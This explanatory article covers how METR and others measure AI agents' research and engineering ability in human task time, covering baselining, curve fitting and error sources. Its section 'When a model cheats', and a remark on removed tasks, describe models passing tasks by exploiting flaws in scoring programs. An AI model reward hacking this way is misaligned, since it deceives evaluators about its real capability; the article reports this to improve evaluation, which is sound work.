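# Measuring AI on research and engineering work against human time and experience

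## What it means to rate AI in human time and experience

AI developers, evaluators and forecasters often describe a system's abilities by comparing it with a person at work. Some evaluators time skilled people on a task, then test whether the system can do it too, so a system that usually completes one-hour tasks ranks above one that completes only five-minute tasks. Others grade the task by the schooling and years of practice a person needs to attempt it, and might conclude that a system works at the level of a new graduate or a senior engineer.

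Most of these systems are agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps.

These ratings can help show whether an AI system has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that certain measures must follow, such as tighter security or a delayed release. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities. The paper comes mostly from researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A developer that sets its threshold at the point where a system could do the work of a research engineer needs a way to measure the system against one.

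### Why test scores are not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. A system's score is very little evidence of what it can do beyond those tasks. The essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had overtaken people on one reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

Kwa and colleagues trace the problem to how people make benchmarks. The tasks are often artificial, with no economic value. Some benchmark makers keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which skews any comparison with people. Benchmarks also saturate quickly, meaning that models soon score near the top and the test no longer separates good systems from better ones. Someone then writes a harder test, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. No single benchmark had questions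 easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that could write complex programs.

Human time puts very different tasks on one scale. In METR's collection, a person needs about 3 seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands) and a minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a program to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests share-trading strategies takes eight hours. Most of these figures come from baseliners, people the evaluator hires to attempt a task while being timed.

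A task that takes people longer is not necessarily harder for a machine. It mostly was in the METR paper by Kwa and colleagues, where the models' average success rate fell as human time rose, and the logarithm of that time accounted for about 80% of the variation. But on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with their real fees, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and a job's fee, which should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors discusses this result but has no explanation for it.

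### Completion, preparation and onboarding

Completion time is how long a person who can already do a task takes to finish it. Preparation time is how long a person needs to gain the training and experience to do the task. Onboarding time is how long a qualified person needs to learn a particular project, codebase or laboratory. People call a task "hard" in any of these three senses, and the confusion matters because the same task can be high on one measure and low on another.

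A company that trains AI models might need two jobs done. The first is to fix a training run across thousands of chips that produces corrupted results at irregular intervals. An engineer with ten years' experience on such systems reads the logs, recognises the pattern and changes one setting, all in 30 minutes. A newcomer could study the same logs for a month without finding the cause.

The second job is to rename an old project's files to match the company's naming scheme. Each change breaks references in other files, which the worker has to repair before making the next. The job takes two working days, and a trainee with a month's instruction could do it.

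| | Fault in the training run | Clean-up of the files |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 30 minutes | 16 hours |
| Preparation time | 10 years | 1 month |

The clean-up takes 32 times as long to complete as the fault repair, but the repair requires 120 times as much preparation time. A forecaster who knew only the completion times would expect AI systems to manage the repair well before the clean-up, and one who knew only the preparation times would expect the reverse.

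The clean-up counts as one long task only because its steps depend on each other. METR's web page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be split among a thousand people.

Timing people on a task holds their preparation time roughly fixed and does not count it. Any such measurement has a reference person, the kind of person whose time or experience serves as the yardstick. METR's is a skilled professional with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates. If ten baseliners tried to fix the fault in the example, nine gave up, and the tenth happened to have the right background and fixed it in half an hour, METR would record it as a 30-minute task.

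Equally skilled people can take different amounts of time on the same task because someone new to a project has to learn it first. A high-context worker already knows the project, while a low-context worker does not. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two on fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If the specialist in the example had joined the company that morning, the 30-minute task might well have taken most of a day. METR asks readers to interpret its two-hour tasks as low-context work that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

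Some of what people learn during preparation and onboarding is tacit knowledge, which they use in their work but have not put, or cannot put, into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. METR says most real work draws on context such as tacit knowledge, earlier conversations, and familiarity with existing code. But it designs its own tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to both agents and baseliners.

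### From pay scales to AI

Rating work by a length of time is older than AI evaluation. Elliott Jaques developed one such method while consulting for Glacier Metals, a British maker of metal parts. His *The Use of Time-Span of Discretion to Measure the Level of Work* (1964) explains how to use it to set pay for particular roles. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner et al., 1969) describes the method's origins and a trial of it in several plants around San Francisco.

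Glacier had recurring disputes over pay differences. The usual remedy was job evaluation, in which an analyst awards points for qualifications, effort, responsibility and working conditions and adds them up. Jaques replaced the points with a single measure, time-span. He held that the demanding part of a job is its discretion, the part that no manager can prescribe in advance. Nobody can measure discretion directly, but it goes with an absence of supervision, whose duration can be measured. So he rated a role by the longest interval between the assignment of a task and its targeted completion. A manager whose longest project is due two years after it is assigned has a time-span of two years, however many hours of work the project needs. Time-span is therefore planned calendar time, which is different from completion time.

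Jaques believed that a job's time-span already accounted for skill, qualifications and experience. Some evidence supported this, since employees in quite different jobs with similar time-spans named similar sums as fair pay, even across national boundaries. The method did badly lower in the hierarchy, where estimates of fair pay varied most, trained analysts disagreed about the time-span of the same job, and Glacier's wage earners would not accept the method even on trial. Laner and colleagues thought the simplest explanation was that time-span captured only part of what people felt their work demanded. Workers probably also expected their pay to reflect special qualifications and the amount of experience a job required, in which case preparation time needed a separate scale.

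Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of measuring AI in human time to the researcher Richard Ngo, and mention similar concepts in work by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposes a continuous scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human-level ability, instead of treating it as a yes-or-no property. A system counts as a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have only time t for each. A 1-minute AGI would have to outperform the experts at answering questions about a short text, a 1-hour AGI at problem sets and legal opinions, and a 1-month AGI at supervising large projects or writing an operating system. Ngo judged that current systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years short of 1-hour AGIs.

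He chose experts because laypeople have too little experience of most tasks for a comparison with them to mean much. For example, beating "most humans" at chess or programming is not well defined.

That choice builds preparation time into the measure. A commenter under the post objected that the physicist Edward Witten could give one-second answers to string theory questions far beyond any AI system, but only because of intuitions he had built up over many years. The commenter also gave the example of spending a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar (a laser range-finder) behaved, and then being able to answer questions about it immediately. Ngo replied that questions fitted to one expert's past studies make an unfair test. He argued that if the task is to spend a month on new lidar research, the framework already predicts that it requires a 1-month AGI.

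His reply counts preparation time as completion time, which seems right for a month of investigation but is harder to accept for a career. Ngo thought a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, since longer projects almost always break down into smaller pieces. Another commenter answered that becoming a surgeon, or learning higher mathematics from scratch, is itself a task that takes more than a year.

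METR turned this idea into a measurement in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, timed people on most of them, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 seconds, and OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had one of about 110 minutes.

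This quantity is narrower than Ngo's. It covers one collection of mostly software tasks, on which an agent has to reach a passing mark, whereas a t-AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of thinking. The common unit has not ended saturation either. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### What a time horizon does not measure

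METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes. This figure expresses the size of a task by how long it takes human baseliners, not how long the model can run unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent may finish a task that takes a person four hours in about an hour, and running all night without achieving anything would not lengthen its horizon.

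The other common misreading is to treat a time horizon as the share of jobs that AI can automate. According to METR, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job, partly because METR's hours are low-context hours, and an employee who knows the project gets more done in a day than a new contractor does. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. The January 2026 note for METR puts them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. A 50% horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, but some work is worth handing over only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation either, because a system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

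Many readers took the March 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The paper forecast only that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for "messiness", the number of features a task has that make real work harder to pin down than a test. Out of a possible 16, the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

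## Choosing the reference person and timing the tasks

METR's time horizons depend on the human time it assigns to each task. The choice of baseliners and the rules they work under can change that time by a factor of two or more.

### From a task to a human time

Kwa and colleagues wanted tasks that require research and software engineering skills, and took them from three sets. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, supplied seven. METR wrote the other 66 because HCAST had nothing short enough to measure models as weak as GPT-2. These "software atomic actions" are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain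 a password.

These tasks are not a random sample of engineering work. Nearly all of them consist of text, and a program has to be able to score the result, which excludes a lot of work whose quality is a matter of judgement. When METR enlarged the collection in January 2026, it said it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks. It estimated that AI progress since 2023 was 20% faster when measured on the new collection than on the old one.

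Each task needs written instructions, usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs long, and any code, data or documents the worker will need. METR also has a person complete every task at least once to check that it is possible. Its own staff do many of these checks, which do not count as baselines.

METR then hires baseliners with experience in the relevant field. They work in the same software environment as the agents, generally with the same instructions and tools, and METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible, and pays them one bonus for succeeding and another for beating the other baseliners' times. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which for three attempts is the cube root of the product of the three times.

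METR uses different rules for the other two sets. On RE-Bench, baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rates all the tasks at eight hours and sets the passing mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. For the very short tasks, METR timed its own employees with a purpose-built web page, because its usual set-up adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is longer than some of the tasks.

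### Few measurements at the long end

The March 2025 results are based on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Of these attempts, 249 were on short tasks, and nearly all of those succeeded. Kwa and colleagues give two totals for the longer tasks that do not quite agree: 286 successes in 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench combined, and 286 successes in about 460 attempts on HCAST alone. METR used only half to three-fifths of the attempts on longer tasks. For 21 HCAST tasks, there was no usable human time, so the researchers estimated one.

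In January 2026 METR replaced this collection with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15 tasks, and revised 53, changing the human times for 26 of those. It made many of the removals and revisions because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty, or an agent could pass the task by exploiting the scoring program.

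| | March 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with a measured human time | 6 | 5 |
| Long tasks with an estimated human time | 8 | 26 |

The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number of them with a measured time fell by one, probably in large part because timing them is expensive. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), and four successful attempts at a 30-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled labour. METR also paid its baseliners for no more than eight hours on a task, which makes longer tasks hard to time.

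Nguyen and Fithian find that 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and 84% of those of eight hours or more, use an expert's estimate of the time instead of a measured time. The estimates are therefore concentrated among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models because those models already succeed at most of the shorter ones.

The larger collection narrowed METR's margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR calculates these ranges as if it knew each human time exactly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for small numbers of attempts and for estimated times, and the ranges became 14% wider. That is a modest change given how many of the long tasks nobody has timed, though allowing for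 random error would not detect estimates that are consistently too high or too low.

By February 2026 models were close to the top of this collection as well. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated" and said the method needed longer tasks. METR released a new version in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original collection, and some that are more open-ended. Both kinds are harder to baseline, because each attempt at a longer task costs more, and someone has to judge whether the baseliner succeeded at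 an open-ended task before the time can count.

### Who the baseliners are

METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who attempt software tasks have more experience than those who attempt machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, so task times in these fields come from slightly different groups of people.

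A less skilled pool of reference people would take longer on every task, which would raise every model's time horizon even if the models stayed the same. A pool of specialists would lower every time horizon. Familiarity with the project has a similar effect, which a later section covers.

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin criticises METR's human times for coming from a small group of people with connections to METR. If he is right, those people may be faster or slower than skilled professionals in general, and adding more attempts from the same circle would not fix the problem. METR's page of measurements lists the baseliners' qualifications but not how METR found them, so it does not resolve his objection. Kwa and colleagues do accept the broader point that a time horizon is always relative to the baseliners' skill and context.

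In ErnestScribbler's analysis, time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if every human time were wrong in the same direction by about as much as one baseliner typically differs from another. A model with a four-hour horizon might really have one of less than two hours or more than nine. The trend is much less sensitive to these errors. Multiplying every human time by the same amount also multiplies every model's horizon by that amount, so the doubling time stays the same. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

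That result would not hold if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners. They would finish sooner than the others would have, so those tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this and asked METR for it.

### Pay, giving up and AI help

Because of METR's bonuses, a baseliner who was stuck could often earn more by making a quick guess or giving up and moving to another task. Kwa and colleagues believe this explains many of the failures. Other baseliners lacked the right expertise, and some stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

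METR discards failed human attempts partly because including them would mean working out how the chance of success on each task depends on the time spent, which would take many more attempts. It also wanted to exclude failures from causes that don't affect a machine, such as boredom. But people also fail because a task is hard, or because it can only be solved with a lucky guess, and an AI model would face the same obstacles. Discarding those failures makes the task look shorter than it is. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Kwa and colleagues say they may therefore be underestimating both the models and how fast the models are improving.

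METR also calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners as if they were a model, counting their failures. It came out at about 1.5 hours, well below the eight hours one might expect from people with up to eight hours of paid time per task. METR considers the figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. The gap shows that a human time horizon depends heavily on whether failures are counted.

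Other features of the procedure make tasks look longer. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to forward a network port. METR thinks its times are probably longer than experts would take in their everyday jobs.

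Time spent on instructions inflates the measured times of short tasks the most, and discarding failed attempts lowers those of long tasks the most. Together, these errors make the range of measured times too narrow, so a model that moves from ten-minute tasks to ten-hour tasks has improved by more than the human times indicate.

METR's rules on AI help also differ between sets. HCAST baseliners could not use certain AI tools, and METR threw out attempts in which they did. RE-Bench baseliners could use AI. They all worked for the same eight hours, so any help they got raised their scores and, with them, the mark a model had to reach to pass. On HCAST, where people worked towards a fixed target, AI help would have shortened their times. Either effect would make models look weaker against people, and more so as the tools improved.

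### Averaging four attempts

Suppose four baseliners attempt a task. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 8 hours, and the fourth gives up after 8 hours.

METR would multiply the three successful times to get 48 and take the cube root, which is 3.6 hours. The arithmetic mean of the same times is 4.3 hours. Neither figure includes the fourth person, who spent eight hours on the task without succeeding.

The simplest way to include the failure is to assume that completion times follow an exponential distribution. This means a person still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have already spent. The best estimate of the average completion time is then the total time everyone worked divided by the number of successes. The four people worked a total of 21 hours and three succeeded, so the estimate is 7.0 hours.

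That assumption is crude. METR reports that its baseliners' times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. Fitting that distribution to the four attempts, with the failure entered as "more than 8 hours", gives a geometric mean of about 5.0 hours.

| | Failure left out | Failure counted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 3.6 hours | 5.0 hours (log-normal) |
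| Arithmetic mean | 4.3 hours | 7.0 hours (exponential) |

Counting one failure in four raises the geometric mean by 37% and the arithmetic mean by 62%. On METR's real data, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR's rule can also, oddly, give a task a shorter rating because fewer people finished it. If the slowest successful person had given up just before finishing, only the times of 2 and 3 hours would remain, and their geometric mean is 2.4 hours. Under the exponential assumption, the estimate would instead rise from 7.0 hours to about 10.5.

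METR prefers the geometric mean because it predicts the models' results better than the arithmetic mean. It also gives less weight to a single very slow attempt. But a company that wants to know what it would cost to have people do the work should use the arithmetic mean, since it would have to pay for slow attempts in full. It would also have to pay for failed attempts.

### Estimating times without baseliners

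Asking an expert to estimate how long a task takes is the cheapest substitute for timing people. METR bases its estimates on similar tasks that people have completed and on how long its staff's test runs took, though those runs do not follow the full baselining rules.

Kwa and colleagues compared expert estimates with people's actual times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Its annotators sorted the problems into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, by how long they would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took longer than the annotators expected, and the gap was widest on the easiest problems. Part of the gap reflects a difference in the reference person, because the contractors had not had those few hours with the code. With the annotators' times, the models' horizons appeared to double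 about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the low estimates for easy problems may explain the difference, since they make the weaker models look worse than they were.

METR has since compared time horizons across many fields and found similar trends in each. Replying to a critic of his Transformer article, Witkin argued that many of the human times in that comparison are annotators' guesses and that the other benchmarks share the faults of METR's. He thinks too many of the benchmarks' errors are correlated for their results to confirm one another.

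A language model can estimate the human times instead, as in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with their own method in *BRIDGE*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 the description of a task and asked how many minutes an expert would need. The prompt also included reference points covering the range of difficulty they expected. These make estimating easier, because the model only has to place the task within that range, but any mistake in them carries over to the estimate.

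BRIDGE itself, published in February 2026, needs no description of the task. Liu and colleagues work backwards from which models succeed at it. They use item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students from the same answers. The probability that a model succeeds at a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

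where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance.

Those difficulty scores have no natural unit. To convert them into hours, Liu and colleagues used METR's 170 tasks, which already had human times, and fitted a straight line between each task's difficulty and the logarithm of its human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. A task two units harder than a typical one-hour task would therefore get a rating of 5.1 hours, even if no person had tried it.

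The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, but the tasks range from one second to 30 hours. If their times were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the typical error on a single task would still be about a factor of four. BRIDGE is therefore better suited to describing a whole benchmark than to rating one task.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of 228 METR tasks and 26 models gives reason to expect especially large errors in the middle of the scale. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so within that range a model's success or failure tells us little about how long a person would need.

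Liu and colleagues report that BRIDGE's predictions agree well with the available human times on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The SWE-bench comparison is a weak test because its human times are annotators' guesses. The Cybench times were measured, but only for the first competitors to solve each challenge, so the reference person is the fastest competitor. Liu and colleagues also found that the length of tasks models can do doubles about every six months, close to METR's estimate of seven, and present this as independent support for METR's trend. The support is only partly independent because BRIDGE converts difficulty into hours using METR's baseliners. If that pool is unusually fast or slow, BRIDGE's hours will be wrong by the same factor.

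BRIDGE is also least useful for the tasks that are most expensive to time. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench challenge that no model had solved, because a task's difficulty can't be estimated reliably if every model fails it. The task could be slightly too hard for the best model or far beyond it. An evaluator who wants to know whether such a task would take a person two days or two months still has to ask an expert or pay someone to do it.

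## Calculating a time horizon

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR gives the model six attempts at each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. A scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits the curve and reads the horizon from it.

### The formula

METR assumes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. Time enters as a logarithm, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian write the formula as

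ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where t is the task's human time and p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task of that length. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, whose logarithm is zero, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. α is the log-odds on a task one unit long (one hour, if t is in hours). β is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles.

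METR chooses the α and β that make the model's actual results most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that 16 variations on one problem together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

The horizon for a success rate q is the length at which p equals q. At 50% the left-hand side is zero, so

h₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

and for any other success rate

h_q = h₅₀ × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)

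For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, meaning its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. One-hour tasks are two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the odds are about 3.3 to 1, a 77% chance of success. Sixteen-hour tasks are two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 23%. An 80% chance of success requires log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39, so tasks must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Halving four hours 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes.

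### Two horizons from one curve

METR publishes both a 50% and an 80% horizon but does not run a separate test for the 80% figure. It calculates both from the same α and β, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon. Results on long tasks can change the 80% horizon even if the model does no better or worse on short ones.

Suppose the model in the example improves from 23% to 50% on sixteen-hour tasks and stays at 77% on one-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope of only 0.3. The 50% horizon rises from 4 hours to 16, but the 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to 39, even though the model did not get worse at either task length.

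Something like this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the highest METR had recorded, while its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.4.

METR fits a separate slope for each model. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon for every model (about a fifth, if the slope is 0.6), so it adds no information and the two trends have to match. This weakens METR's argument, made on its page, that the similar trends at 50% and 80% suggest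 horizons at higher success rates are probably growing in a similar way.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. A penalty on the slope makes the curve flatter. If a model succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon increases. For example, if the data fix the 80% horizon at 48 minutes, lowering the slope from 0.6 to 0.5 moves the 50% horizon from 4 hours to 5.5. As this would predict, METR's correction lowered recent models' horizons, by up to 20%.

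### Current values

The time horizons of leading models have grown from minutes to days in under four years. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which reports METR's measurements as of April 2026.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | about 6 hours |
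| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 16 hours or more |

METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours falls within that range, so the apparent doubling in two months could be partly or wholly noise. David Rein of METR has described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

The top of the range is much further from the estimate than the bottom is, because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. It needs successes to rule out a very short horizon and failures to rule out a very long one, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. When a model fails at few tasks, many curves fit its results about equally well, and they cross 50% at very different lengths. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it added Claude Mythos Preview. A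 measurement above 16 hours shows that the model's horizon is longer than most of the tasks, but gives little indication of how much longer.

The older values also come from more than one collection of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old ranges. It left out some models that were no longer available and others that had never been near the frontier. It also left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

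METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is presumably the 50% horizon, but the figure is too rough to compare closely with those in the table. Kinniment and colleagues describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their account of the update.

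*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, describes a similar estimate made by a different method. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of model capability to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is weak confirmation, because converting an index into hours relies on models whose time horizons have already been measured.

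### When a model cheats

A model can pass a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score of each suspicious attempt. For a model that cheats often, these decisions can affect the time horizon more than any other part of the calculation.

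If the model with the four-hour horizon makes 100 attempts at sixteen-hour tasks, it might solve 23 honestly, pass 27 by cheating and fail 50. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 77% of the time and never cheats. An evaluator could score the 27 cheating attempts in three ways, and a curve through the success rates at the two task lengths gives a different horizon for each.

| Cheating attempts | Success at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
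|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 23% | 4 hours |
| Left out | 32% | 5.4 hours |
| Count as successes | 50% | 16 hours |

When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task properly if there had been no shortcut. Leaving such attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, but a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck. An evaluator who has to decide whether a model is below a dangerous level of ability should look at the highest of the resulting time horizons as well as the lowest. The best remedy is to repair the task and run it again.

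### Whether human time predicts difficulty

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, as they mostly were in METR's original data. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

The simplest version of that idea assumes a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every hour of human work. A model with an even chance on four-hour tasks would then have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes and would succeed at only 6% of sixteen-hour tasks. Any model's 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon, but in the published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 it was nearly eleven times. Success therefore declines with task length much more gradually than a constant risk implies, which suggests that tasks of the same length vary greatly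 in difficulty for a model.

When a model attempts the same task repeatedly, it often succeeds every time or fails every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all the models they studied, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length.

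A 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed if it tries again. GPT-5 failed all six of its attempts at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would have failed all six at only about 2% of them.

### The flat stretch

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log₂ t with a spline, a smooth curve that could bend to fit the data but could not go down. They used the same spline for all 26 models, so it describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general.

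The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line everywhere else. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was just an accident of these tasks by dividing the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The new method beat the shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's published ranges. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so including the flat stretch changes the estimated history of AI progress more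 than the latest values.

They also calculated each model's ability as a plain score, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to rank models well and space them sensibly by ability on its tasks. The error in the middle of the chart comes from converting that ability into human time.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes a broader objection. Saying that AI is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, because each one measures something related to capability and the relationship may bend. The flat stretch is one such bend. Another could lie beyond 30 hours, where the original collection had no tasks, and METR's straight-line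 formula would not reveal it.

### Other kinds of work

Time horizons differ widely between the fields METR has compared, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite as examples METR's study of video understanding and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of labour-market tasks. SWE-Lancer, where a job's fee did not predict success, may be another example.

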